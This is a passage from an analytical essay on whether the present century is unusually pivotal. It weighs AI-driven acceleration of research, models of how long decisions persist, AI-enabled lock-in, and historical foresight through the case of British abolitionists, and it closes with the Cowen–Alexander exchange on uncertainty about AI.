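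The argument's obvious weakness is that research needs experiments as well as thought. In 2022 a commenter on Schliesser's post argued that a superintelligence able to think up years' worth of ideas in microseconds would still have to test them, and that the ideas from its first twenty microseconds would all compete for funding. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields such as mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments, that simulations can replace some of the others, and that abundant AI labour could design the rest extremely well. To be safe, they raise the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold. They compare this with a ten-billion-fold increase in AI research effort, although their own cautious scenario gives only a ten-million-fold increase, which is still a thousand times the requirement.

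A different model, which MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to Philip Trammell, removes most of this margin. In this model, AI researchers first do the tasks that many can work on at once. The remaining work increasingly consists of experiments that must be done in sequence, so progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort over a decade would raise productivity growth from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent by the decade's end. If effort grows steadily, the average is about 10.6 percent, and the decade brings roughly 70 years' worth of progress. The calculation also ignores the tendency of discoveries to get harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that on this model their case "no longer seems clear".

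Another criticism concerns AI that improves itself. According to Harris's *Summary* of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, Thorstad sees little strong evidence for a rapid rise to superintelligence and several factors that could slow it. This counts against the most extreme scenarios, but MacAskill and Moorhouse give such self-improvement only about even odds of producing accelerating progress, and their main forecast doesn't rely on it. Trammell's model is the more serious challenge because it applies even if AI becomes as capable as they expect. Yet 70 years of progress in a decade would still be extraordinarily fast, so the dispute is more about how large the acceleration would be than whether there would be one.

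If MacAskill and Moorhouse are roughly right, people would face many important decisions within a few years. They use the term "grand challenge" for any development whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference in value between immediate, painless extinction and the best achievable outcome. Their examples include AI takeover, new weapons, seizures of power by small groups, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. They imagine the century after 1925 running ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, the bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours.

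MacAskill makes a similar argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, the AI research group where he works. He expects many of the decisive technologies to arrive within years or decades during a period of explosive development, so the future could go quite suddenly from wide open to largely settled. This is the critical-technology mechanism at ten times the speed, which in the worked example would raise the chance of a decisive technology from about 0.4 to 4 percent per decade and cut the time to respond from 23 years to a little over two. Negotiating a treaty can take longer than that. Whether people could foresee the effects of their choices at such a pace, and whether the results would last, are further questions.

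The acceleration would also shrink each person's share of the research effort. Humans would still do half of the thinking when AI first matches human researchers, but only about a ten-millionth of it once AI's contribution has grown ten-million-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that this makes some early work pointless. Someone who searches for new drugs by hand today, for example, helps only until AI takes over the search. During the acceleration, whoever directs the AI systems would have most of the influence.

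But they argue that some opportunities exist only before growth accelerates. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future resources to a one-in-five chance of controlling everything, so both could gain by agreeing in advance to share. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to make that agreement. Institutions also take years to build, and the people in office when the acceleration begins will probably still be in office when the main decisions come. If this is right, ordinary people may have the most influence shortly before change becomes fastest, while the world economy is still growing at about 3 percent a year.

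## Whether what is decided in a fast-changing time lasts

An agreement between the United States and China to share the future's resources would achieve little if it broke down during the acceleration that followed. New weapons, new leaders and new reasons to cheat could appear within a few years of the signing. Most choices made in the growth era have a milder version of this problem. Rapid change may allow people to reconsider a question that had been settled for centuries, but if the change continues, it may undo the new answer too. Present choices can have long-term influence only if later change eventually stops undoing them.

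### Effects that later events cancel

Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, offers a simple model of persistence, or how long an effect lasts. He considers attempts to put the world into a better state, in the hope that it will stay there, when it would otherwise have stayed in a worse one. The better state could be the survival of civilisation or a democratic constitution. If a campaign wins such a constitution, a coup might later abolish it. Or, if the campaign had failed, a revolution might have brought in the same constitution a few years later. Tarsney calls both "exogenous nullifying events". After either one, the country's state no longer depends on whether the campaign succeeded.

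If nullifying events occur at a constant average rate of r per year, the probability that an effect survives for t years is:

P(survival) = e^(−rt)

The expected duration of the effect is 1/r. Suppose r is 0.1 percent a year in a slow-changing world and 1 percent in a fast-changing one. The expected duration then falls from 1,000 years to 100. About 37 percent of effects last at least 1,000 years in the slow world, but only about 1 in 22,000 do in the fast one.

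Tarsney doesn't connect the rate to economic growth, but the two are plausibly linked. Suppose each doubling of world output has the same chance of overturning any earlier decision. A century of 3 percent growth would then bring thirty times as many decisive technologies as one of 0.1 percent growth, but each decision about them would last only a thirtieth as long. These effects cancel, so the critical-technology argument doesn't show that the fast century is more pivotal unless something eventually stops decisions from being overturned.

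Tarsney tests how much the rate of nullifying events matters by comparing two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would, on his deliberately pessimistic assumption, raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. He counts only the benefits that come after those thousand years. If humanity then spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the work on existential risk does more good as long as nullifying events happen less than about once every 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, they must happen less than once every 83 million years.

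Settling other stars also makes the rate more important, because the effects that last longest reach a much larger civilisation. Over part of the range Tarsney considers, dividing the rate by 10 multiplies the expected value by 10,000, compared with about 10 if humanity stays on Earth. His other assumptions also matter a great deal. If $1 million reduced the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and the solar system one day supported 100 times as much value as it does now, the work on existential risk would have the higher expected value at any rate below about 0.6 percent a year, even if humanity stayed on Earth. That threshold lies between the slow and fast rates in the illustration.

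Tarsney suspects that changes to institutions and values are nullified at a higher rate than changes to the risk of extinction. Later people can undo a reform fairly easily, or achieve it themselves if the first attempt fails. Even the effects of extinction may not be permanent. In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than half, provided most other mammals survived. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. If those civilisations were as good as ours, preventing human extinction would be worth about 75 percent less than it seems. But replacements could take hundreds of millions of years to appear, far longer than any constitution has lasted.

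### Turbulence followed by a stable state

Tarsney keeps the rate constant partly for simplicity and partly to avoid favouring longtermism. He thinks it plausible but speculative that danger will fall after a "time of perils", because few people a century ago could have imagined the risks that now worry us most, and later technology may bring new ones. He also starts counting a thousand years from now, when any such period may be over, but the growth era falls at least partly within the thousand years he leaves out.

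His formula can be extended to cover this period. Suppose the rate r stays high until the world settles into a stable state, and is zero afterwards. A choice made T years before the world settles then has a probability of e^(−rT) of surviving into the stable state.

| Time before the settling | Chance of survival at 1 percent a year | Chance of survival at 0.1 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 years | 5 percent | 74 percent |
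| 100 years | 37 percent | 90 percent |
| 30 years | 74 percent | 97 percent |

If the stable state lasts a million years, then at the 1 percent rate a choice made 30 years before it begins has an expected duration of about 740,000 years, and a choice made 300 years before has one of about 50,000 years. If no stable state ever began, both would be expected to last only 100 years. Almost all of the expected duration therefore comes from the chance of reaching the stable state.

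74 percent appears twice in the table because survival depends on r multiplied by T, the expected number of nullifying events before the settling. If all change became ten times as fast, these events would come ten times as often, but the settling would come in a tenth of the time, so the chance of survival would stay the same. Fast change therefore doesn't in itself make a decision more or less likely to last. That depends on how much upheaval is still to come, which the growth rate doesn't measure.

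This complicates the idea that people have most influence shortly before AI speeds up research. Suppose the world settles after a decade in which everything changes ten times as fast, and someone makes a choice 20 years before that decade begins. The choice has to survive 20 years at an annual risk of 1 percent and 10 years at 10 percent. It has a 30 percent chance of lasting, compared with the 74 percent that the table gives for 30 ordinary years. A choice made halfway through the decade would have a 61 percent chance. If only persistence mattered, it would therefore be better to act late, but by then most people may have lost the power to affect anything.

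Uncertainty about the rate at which effects disappear makes early choices more likely to last than the average rate would suggest. If the annual rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.1 percent, an effect has a 40 percent chance of surviving 300 years, the average of 5 percent at the higher rate and 74 percent at the lower. The midpoint rate of 0.55 percent would give only 19 percent. As Tarsney points out, the longer an effect survives, the more reason we have to think its rate is low. In this example, anyone who found the effect still in place after 300 years should be about 94 percent confident that its rate was 0.1 percent.

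### Were earlier centuries too far from the transition?

In a footnote to his Cold Takes series, Karnofsky replied that the effects of earlier periods on the AI transition were chaotic and unpredictable compared with those of actions closer to it. The extended model shows how much being closer could matter. Suppose the world settles in 2060, the year by which Karnofsky gave transformative AI a 50 percent chance of arriving. If a choice has a 1 percent chance of being undone each year, one made in 1760 has a 5 percent chance of surviving until 2060, while one made in 2030 has a 74 percent chance, about fifteen times as high.

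That is a large advantage, but other differences could outweigh it. On Roodman's figures, a given sum of money was 100 times as large a share of world output in 1820 as in 2019. A choice made in 2019 is only about seven times as likely to survive until 2060 as one made in 1820. If influence depended only on these two factors, a donor in 1820 would have had about fourteen times as much as one in 2019. For the 2019 donor to have more, the rate at which choices are undone would have to be above about 2.3 percent a year.

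Karnofsky therefore needs to claim that earlier effects were unpredictable, not that they didn't last. A chance meeting in 1760 may have led to a marriage and so changed who has been born ever since, but nobody could have used the meeting to improve the twenty-first century. His reply may still succeed if people can now foresee the effects of their actions much better, but it would then depend largely on that foresight.

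The reply is also about typical actions, and some early actions were unusually durable. MacAskill suggests that the American founders might turn out to have shaped the very long term. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries. If the United States were the first to develop superintelligence, and AI systems then enforced institutions based on those values, the founders would have pushed the future in a direction they wanted. At a loss rate of 1 percent a year, a choice made in 1787 would have about a 7 percent chance of surviving until 2060. It is therefore unsurprising that one notable political project survived out of the many begun in the eighteenth century, but the founders also deliberately made the constitution hard to amend.

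The most important outcome could also have been decided already. Marginal Revolution's *Which is the hingy-est century?* (2022) starts from the view that war is a greater danger to civilisation than AI. It argues that the second half of the twentieth century might be the most pivotal time if the relatively peaceful order built after the Second World War lasts indefinitely. But eighty years is too short to show that the peace is permanent. If war between great powers had a 1 percent chance of breaking out each year, there would still be about a 45 percent chance of eighty years without one.

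### How AI could stop later change from undoing earlier choices

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) give the most detailed account of how AI could make the rate of nullification fall close to zero. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that people could use such AI to build institutions that pursued almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

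Such an institution would first have to preserve its values. With advanced AI, it could store entire minds, either simulations of its human founders or AI systems trained to share their aims, and consult them about new situations. A written constitution, by contrast, leaves later readers to argue over what its words mean. Digital error correction could keep the stored minds unchanged by comparing copies and repairing any that differ. If the copies were kept in many places, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate campaign could destroy them all.

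The institution would also have to keep acting on those values. AI systems that learn from experience might gradually change their aims, as people do. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original version of a system whenever an important decision comes up, or having many systems vote. If nine systems each had an independent 1 percent chance of misjudging a question, the chance of a majority misjudging it would be about 1 in 80 million. Voting wouldn't help if the same argument or experience misled them all, but the institution could keep its systems away from such influences, even if that meant halting progress in philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could remove practically all the internal drift it wanted to.

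Finally, it would need protection from outside threats. If most of the world's economic and military powers supported it, its AI systems could outnumber any opponents and watch them closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons. It could survive a volcanic winter by using energy sources that don't depend on sunlight. Finnveden and colleagues see alien civilisations and eventually running out of usable energy as the main remaining threats.

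A decision can have lasting effects even if society keeps changing. Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the future becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out falls from high to much lower. MacAskill adopts their definition and gives the example of whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence. Either country's government might later change almost beyond recognition, but which one won could still affect what the future was like.

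MacAskill also describes ways lock-in could happen without an institution designed to last forever. Rulers have always died, and their successors have wanted different things, but he imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his own mind. Leaders who could design their citizens' preferences wouldn't need to spy on them, because nobody would want to rebel. If star systems turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claimed them first could keep them indefinitely, so the rules for dividing them up might matter for billions of years.

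Lock-in could even begin before the technology for permanent control exists. In MacAskill's example, a world government makes itself very likely to stay in power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". With a 90 percent chance of getting through each stage, the government would have about a 17 percent chance of lasting a million years, which would take only 17 stages. A government with a constant 1 percent risk of losing power each year would have almost the same chance of surviving the first decade, but essentially no chance of lasting a million years.

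MacAskill cites the forecasting website Metaculus as an indicator of when AGI might arrive. In 2025, its forecast was a 77 percent chance by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100. He roughly estimates that the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes differ in value, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. A one-in-three chance that this century settles everything, and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing, would produce the same reduction.

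A third of the variance is an enormous share for one century out of perhaps millions, so MacAskill's estimate strongly supports the idea that this is a pivotal time. It also implies that about two-thirds will remain for later people. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot. The comparison is a good answer to people who expect history's turmoil to continue just because it has lasted so long, but it doesn't show that anyone can choose the outcome, since gamblers can't choose the slot.

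### Reasons to doubt lasting lock-in

In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel pointed out that history contains very few examples of long-lasting lock-in. The major religions have lasted for thousands of years, but he found it hard to think of much else that had lasted even for hundreds. Cases where people could have predicted what would be good to lock in are even rarer. He thought irreversible decisions about AI probably wouldn't come soon, even if AI advanced rapidly.

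His forecast is now eight years old, but the historical record is still good evidence that rates of nullification have usually been high. It is weaker evidence about a world without some of the causes of past change. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, lists several such causes: ageing and death, the replacement of one generation by the next, rulers' limited ability to monitor their societies, natural disasters, and governments' own wish for improvement. Advanced technology could greatly weaken each of these, but no ruler in history had that technology, so the record cannot show how long decisions would last if people did not die or lose control.

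Competition between societies is harder to remove. A government with complete control at home could still lose a war, and Karnofsky accepts that technology seems less likely to end this danger than the others. It might end if the first country to develop advanced AI gained a lead equal to several centuries of progress, if the great powers divided the galaxy by treaty, or if defence became much easier than attack. A critique on Robin Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*, argued instead that competition would continue and leave a world of beings who did almost nothing but work. That future might be stable and predictable, but present choices about values would have little effect on it, because competition would favour the same kinds of beings regardless.

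Finnveden and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that most people would reach fairly similar ideas about what is good if they thought for long enough. The values that prevailed might then last for billions of years, but a reformer today would achieve little by promoting them, since, in Tarsney's terms, later events would have produced the better state anyway.

The case for lock-in also depends on people wanting it. Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that extreme stability is feasible, and they concede that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change. MacAskill replies that people with power have constantly tried to entrench themselves and their beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 Cathars, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Mary I of England burned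 Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. These examples are convincing evidence that powerful people want to entrench their beliefs, but Mary's policy lasted only until Elizabeth reversed it.

Karnofsky has another argument for expecting lock-in eventually. A society that avoids lock-in could still adopt it in any later year, but one that adopts it may never be able to leave. If the chance of adoption were 1 percent per century, lock-in would be more than 99 percent likely within 50,000 years. This argument works only if lock-in is permanent. If lock-in also had a 1 percent chance of breaking down each century, the world would be locked in only about half the time over the long run. Each lock-in would last about 10,000 years on average, which is longer than any empire has lasted but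 far short of millions of years.

MacAskill's argument is part of the essay series *Better Futures*. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his arguments "surprisingly robust". It also says that many of the actions he recommends may not have the intended effect, or any effect, but should improve the future on average if much gets settled this century. That seems fair. There is a fairly strong case that AI could make lasting lock-in possible, but the claim that lock-in will happen within a few decades depends on a chain of uncertain forecasts.

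Even a modest probability of lock-in greatly increases how long a present choice can be expected to last. Suppose there is only a 10 percent chance that the world settles in 30 years into a state lasting a million years. If the choice has a 1 percent chance of being undone each year until then, it has about a 7 percent chance of lasting that long, which gives it an expected duration of about 74,000 years. Tarsney worries that the case for longtermism may depend on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits. The 7 percent chance here isn't minuscule, but one person's chance of changing the choice in the first place may well be.

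### Acceleration, stagnation and collapse

The growth era could end in further acceleration up to some physical limit, in stagnation or in collapse. The table compares what these endings would do to the persistence of a choice made now. In every case the rate of nullification is 1 percent a year for the next 20 years. The later rates are assumptions chosen for illustration:

| What happens after 20 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
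|---|---|---|
| Ten years at 10 percent, then a stable state | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| Acceleration at 10 percent a year, with no stable state | almost none | almost none |
| Stagnation at 0.1 percent a year | 31 percent | 0.004 percent |
| A collapse that one choice in ten survives, then 0.1 percent a year | 3 percent | 0.0004 percent |

Acceleration can make present decisions last exceptionally long or hardly at all. If it leads to what MacAskill calls technological maturity, when people have discovered essentially everything they could discover, new inventions can no longer upset earlier arrangements. If competition instead keeps the world in turmoil, very little that people decide now will last. We therefore can't judge the influence of the present from the expectation of acceleration without considering whether and how it would stop.

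Stagnation would preserve decisions about as well as successful acceleration over a thousand years, but far worse over ten thousand. A world with little new technology would have fewer upheavals, so institutions from the end of the growth era might survive for many centuries. But if growth stopped before anyone developed advanced AI, rulers would still die, generations would still replace one another and countries would still fight. These causes of change undid most political arrangements in the agricultural era, when growth was close to zero. If growth stopped after the arrival of advanced AI, stagnation could itself be the stable state.

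A collapse would destroy many institutions at once, although some ideas could survive it, as Christianity survived the fall of the western Roman Empire. How long the benefit of preventing a collapse lasts depends on what would have followed it. If civilisation would have recovered within a few thousand years and ended up much the same, the benefit would last only that long. If it would never have recovered, the benefit could last as long as civilisation does.

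## Whether people in a fast-changing time can steer it

A wrong choice that lasts a million years does harm for a million years. Persistence therefore gives people influence only if they can tell which choices are better, and the numbered argument usually assumes this foresight. Fast change might weaken it, because more will happen between an action and its long-run effects. Rapid growth could then make a time more pivotal but leave its people with less influence.

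### Long projects need a stable world

MacAskill raises this possibility himself, in the second of his two caveats to the argument from growth. He says that people can plan and fund very long projects more easily in a very stable environment. Most people care mainly about their own period, so they neglect projects whose benefits come only much later, and longtermists can fund the best of them cheaply. Rapid change removes this advantage, because a reliable long-term plan would depend on technological changes that nobody can predict.

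In the 1830s, for example, the Swedish state began planting oaks on the island of Visingsö so that its navy would have timber for warships. The oaks grew as the planners expected and were ready in the 1970s, but the planners hadn't foreseen that navies would turn to iron and steel about a century before then.

Rapid technological change could greatly reduce the return longtermists get from projects that others neglect. Suppose a project costs $8,000 and will produce $1 million of benefits in 100 years. People who discount the future at 5 percent a year value it at about $7,600, so they won't fund it. Someone who gives future benefits full weight gets $125 of benefit for each dollar. Now suppose technology changes so fast that the project has only a 1 percent chance of still being useful in 100 years. The expected benefit falls to $10,000, or $1.25 for each dollar. People who discount the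 future still won't fund the project, and longtermists now have little reason to do so.

MacAskill's caveat concerns how long a project takes to work, not how long its effects last. The oaks needed 140 years before they could be of any use. Vasily Arkhipov needed a few minutes to calm the captain of B-59, and if he prevented a nuclear war, people have benefited ever since. The caveat gives no reason to doubt actions like his. It does suggest that longtermists have less of an advantage in such cases, since people who care only about their own lifetimes also want to avoid a nuclear war.

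Another way to cope with unpredictable change is to build up money or a group of capable people and decide how to use them once the situation is clearer. MacAskill counts this as investment, so his measure of influence excludes it. If such flexible plans are the best options in a fast-changing world, that is evidence against the view that direct spending now is unusually valuable.

The caveat is plausible, but MacAskill gives no historical evidence for it, and slow-changing ages don't seem to have produced many wise long-term projects. He thinks a philanthropist in 1600 might well have spent a fortune suppressing heresy. A stable world would have made that plan easier to carry out, and so more harmful.

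### The Englishman of 1780

Garfinkel made a broader argument about foresight in the 2018 talk where he doubted that AI would soon lock anything in. He began with an intuitive case for working on AI: the future matters most, technology will probably make it very different from the present, and AI looks likely to bring especially large changes, so working on AI seems a very good way to affect the future.

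Garfinkel finds the premises fairly convincing but doesn't think the conclusion follows. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all transformed the world, yet he finds it very difficult to imagine what anyone could have done early in their development to have a lasting and foreseeably good effect. His example is an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well for people living today. Although this man lives at the start of one of the largest transitions in history, it is unclear that he could do much about it.

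Garfinkel uses "leverage" to mean finding something that could go either way and will probably stay whichever way it goes, with results that people can foresee to be good or bad. He says long-term importance is perhaps necessary for leverage but certainly not sufficient.

We can test this by asking what the Englishman could have done to improve the future. Suppose he would have wanted to prevent global warming if he had known about it. Scientists didn't show that carbon dioxide traps heat until the middle of the next century, so he had no reason to worry about coal. Even if someone had told him, he lacked the power to make Britain give up its best source of energy, and every other country would have had to give it up too. Or suppose he wanted future workers to be well off. His best guess might have been to campaign against the machines that were putting spinners out of work, but if he had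 succeeded, the spinners' descendants would probably have been poorer.

Garfinkel applies the same standard to three specific worries about AI. The first is that AI could make war between great powers more likely. He thinks this is plausible, but in 2018 hardly anyone had studied it, and a medium-sized war by historical standards might not affect the distant future much. The second is lock-in, and he finds it hard to guess which features of the world would still be good after everything around them had changed. The third is that a powerful AI system could cause a catastrophe by accident. The published arguments for this relied heavily on abstract concepts and thought experiments, and most were written before the rise of deep learning, the method behind current AI.

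Even so, Garfinkel was fairly optimistic about work on AI safety and governance. He knew of no cause that people could be highly confident would have a long-term effect, so he ranked AI well above most alternatives because it had a plausible way of having one. He also guessed that fewer than a hundred people were then working on these problems with the very long term in mind. His optimism was about which cause to choose in 2018, and the best cause that year could still be a poor one compared with what people can do at other times.

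### A campaign that began seven years later

Thomas Clarkson, an Englishman who turned twenty in 1780, helped to found the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the African Slave Trade in 1787. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807 and passed an act to free the slaves in Britain's colonies in 1833, and today no country permits slavery by law. Clarkson therefore seems to have had a lasting and foreseeably good effect. But he had influence only if abolition depended on the campaign, and historians have argued for more than eighty years about whether it did.

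Eric Williams, later the prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, gave the classic economic explanation of British abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). As the historian David Brion Davis summarised it in a 1988 review for The New York Review of Books, Williams argued that profits from slavery helped finance the Industrial Revolution, but that Britain's Caribbean colonies declined irreversibly after American independence. In his account, they were producing too much sugar by the early nineteenth century and holding back the British economy. Williams granted that the abolitionists ran one of the greatest propaganda campaigns ever, but he thought overproduction was the real reason for both the 1807 ban on the slave trade and emancipation in 1833. If he was right, something like abolition would have happened without Clarkson.

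In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher disputed the claim of decline. He showed that British trade with the West Indies grew sharply between the early 1780s and the end of the century, and that the islands' share of all British overseas trade peaked in the early 1800s. This means Parliament banned the slave trade while British slavery was still expanding, and the ban damaged Britain's economic interests. Davis judged that a decade of debate had destroyed a vital part of Williams's argument.

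In *Capitalism and Antislavery*, Drescher argues that ordinary people who neither owned slaves nor depended on slavery "played a direct and decisive role" in ending it, so he doesn't credit a few heroic reformers either. Two-thirds of the eligible men in Manchester signed the city's first petition against the slave trade, which organisers circulated in January 1788. In 1833 almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation, and 187,000 women signed one of these, which was nearly half a mile long. Davis admired this research but complained that Drescher wrote as if public opinion had mobilised itself. Drescher says little about the local activists who called the meetings and collected the signatures, and doesn't explain why this cause did so much better than dozens of others.

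In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown concentrates on how the antislavery movement began. Many people in eighteenth-century Britain already thought slavery was wrong, but hardly any did anything about it. Brown argues that the American Revolution made action possible. British and American politicians blamed each other for slavery during their quarrel, and after Britain lost the war, some of its elite began to ask what else was wrong with the empire. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the least likely step was for a movement to emerge. Once it existed, success was far more likely, because the campaigners could keep trying for decades until politics turned in their favour.

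Brown has stated his view with different degrees of confidence. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were very unlikely given what the world had been like in the eighteenth. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, he says that today's global consensus against slavery wasn't inevitable, but he doesn't call it unlikely. He considers Clarkson the most important person in the English movement, but thinks there might still have been a different movement if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six. He says there is no way to know how things would have gone.

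The evidence against Williams's version is strong. Brown knows of no case in the Americas where slaveholders gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable, and he thinks it could have lasted well into the twentieth century. His view and Drescher's can be reconciled, since a mass movement can be decisive and still need somebody to start it. The choice between them mainly affects how much influence we attribute to each person. Hundreds of thousands of people each contributed a little if the main constraint was public support, while a handful had a great deal of influence if it was founding the movement.

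Even a cautious estimate of the founders' impact is high. The economic historian David Eltis estimated that traders would have shipped about 290,000 more Africans across the Atlantic without British pressure on other countries, and at least another 250,000 if Britain's own trade had stayed open from 1811 to 1830. If a dozen founders together raised the chance of these measures by only 10 percentage points, they spared about 54,000 people in expectation, or 4,500 each, not counting the nearly 800,000 people whom Parliament freed.

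### How much the abolitionists foresaw

The campaigners' forecasts were often wrong. Most campaigners expected slavery itself to decline steadily once the slave trade ended. When that didn't happen, they called for a register of slaves to prevent smuggling, then rules for milder treatment, then gradual emancipation and finally immediate emancipation. The British ban also helped planters in Cuba and Brazil, who went on importing people from Africa. Later in the century, European governments used the fight against slavery as an excuse for colonising the continent.

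The abolitionists succeeded despite these mistakes because they were attacking a harm that was already happening. Clarkson didn't need to know what the world would be like in 1850 to know that the slave trade was terrible in 1787. The movement also lasted long enough to benefit from events it hadn't caused. The ministry that ended the trade came to power for unrelated reasons after William Pitt died in 1806, and the electoral reform of 1832 brought in a Parliament more open to emancipation.

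Clarkson's example partly answers Garfinkel. It shows that an Englishman in the 1780s could do something of lasting value and foresee that it would be good. But Garfinkel had asked how such a person could steer industrialisation, and Clarkson didn't do that. One of the best opportunities of the decade was to campaign against slavery, an institution thousands of years old, and it had little to do with the new machines. Someone who chose what to work on by asking which technology would change the world most would have missed it. We also know about Clarkson because he won, and many other reformers of the time believed just as sincerely that posterity would thank them.

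Fast growth played at most a mixed part in creating the opportunity. It made slavery more valuable, since richer consumers wanted more of what slaves produced. British sugar consumption rose by 80 percent between 1785 and 1805, and cotton imports quadrupled. But Drescher traces popular opposition to slavery partly to life in Britain's growing commercial towns, along with widespread literacy and a tradition of political activism. Eltis suggests that forced labour began to seem out of date because employers were coming to rely on wages and the desire for consumer goods to get people to work.

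Brown says that historians haven't settled how abolition and the Industrial Revolution were connected. But he firmly rejects the idea that people simply become more humane as they get richer, noting that the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. On his account, a lost war did more than growth to make abolition an open question. Abolition is therefore good evidence that people can improve the long run, but poor evidence that fast growth helps them do it.

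### When mistakes do harm

Weak foresight reduces influence most when mistakes do harm instead of wasting resources. The table counts a good choice as one unit of good. If a bad choice does one unit of harm, someone whose accuracy falls from 60 to 52 percent loses four-fifths of their influence, which drops from 0.2 units to 0.04. If a bad choice does neither good nor harm, the same fall in accuracy reduces their influence by only 13 percent.

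| Chance of being right | Mistakes do nothing | Mistakes do equal harm | Mistakes do twice as much harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 60 percent | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 52 percent | 0.52 | 0.04 | −0.44 |

Suppose mistakes do twice as much harm as successes do good. A person who is right 60 percent of the time will then do more harm than good on average. If they know their success rate, they can avoid this by doing nothing, but if they think it is 80 percent, they will go ahead, and more resources will increase the damage.

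Some people who work on AI safety think their own movement has gone from the first column to the second. While it was small, a failed project wasted little more than money and time. Now that the movement influences governments, a mistake can do as much damage as a success does good. They compare it with the environmental movement, whose opposition to nuclear power probably kept some countries burning coal for longer. They also worry that safety advocates are working against each other. Those who fear that AI will let small groups do enormous damage tend to favour central control, while those who fear the concentration of power tend to favour decentralisation. A measure that reduces one danger may increase the other, so an advocate who can't tell which is worse may be close to the bottom row of the table.

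Rapid change can easily reduce accuracy to such levels. Suppose a plan starts out helpful but then meets a series of unforeseen developments, such as new technologies. Each has a 20 percent chance of reversing the plan's effect, from good to bad or from bad to good. The probability that the effect is good is 80 percent after one development, 68 percent after two (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), 61 percent after three, and 52 percent after six.

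If one such development comes with each doubling of world output, six of them take about 140 years at 3 percent growth and more than 4,000 years at 0.1 percent. People in the agricultural era could then have planned with the same accuracy about thirty times as far ahead as people today. This surely exaggerates the difference, because wars and plagues upset plans even when the economy grew slowly. As with persistence, speed makes no difference to someone who cares only about how the world finally settles, because their accuracy depends on how many developments are still to come before that point.

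### Cowen and Alexander on the return of "moving" history

The economist Tyler Cowen was much more pessimistic about foresight in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published on Marginal Revolution in March 2023. He writes that almost all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", in which their country dominated much of the world and they saw no truly radical technological change. He thinks AI is now bringing such change, so people will have to live in "moving" history again, and hardly anyone is ready for it.

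World output grew by several percent a year throughout the period Cowen describes as a standstill. If he is right, fast growth can continue for decades without radical new technology, so the growth rate is a poor guide to how hard the future is to foresee and to how many decisive technologies people are likely to encounter.

Cowen's main example is the printing press. He says it made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also brought the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he suggests that it contributed to Europe's religious wars. Nobody at the beginning had any real idea what printing or fossil fuels would bring, and he thinks the same is true of AI. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific long-term scenario, including human extinction, is unlikely. He also suspects that long arguments about the future make people too gloomy, because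 it is much easier to describe destruction than to explain how a complicated new world would hold together. He concludes that Americans should continue with AI because the old stability is ending anyway, and they should at least gain something from the upheaval.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would know what was going to happen, but that would not be a reason to relax.

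Alexander tries three ways of making Cowen's argument work. The first is to appeal to humanity's record of surviving about a hundred major inventions since it took up farming. Alexander answers with a different record, in which about a dozen species in the human line each gave rise to a more intelligent species that wiped it out. None of those species built its successor, and how each one died out is far from certain, but he needs only to show that people can choose a record to suit their conclusion. The second way is to list a hundred possible outcomes and give each 1 percent. That fails because anyone could make extinction look less likely by adding more harmless stories about aliens to the list. The third is to treat anything unproven as impossible. He says doctors did this early in the COVID pandemic when they told people there was no evidence of the virus spreading between humans.

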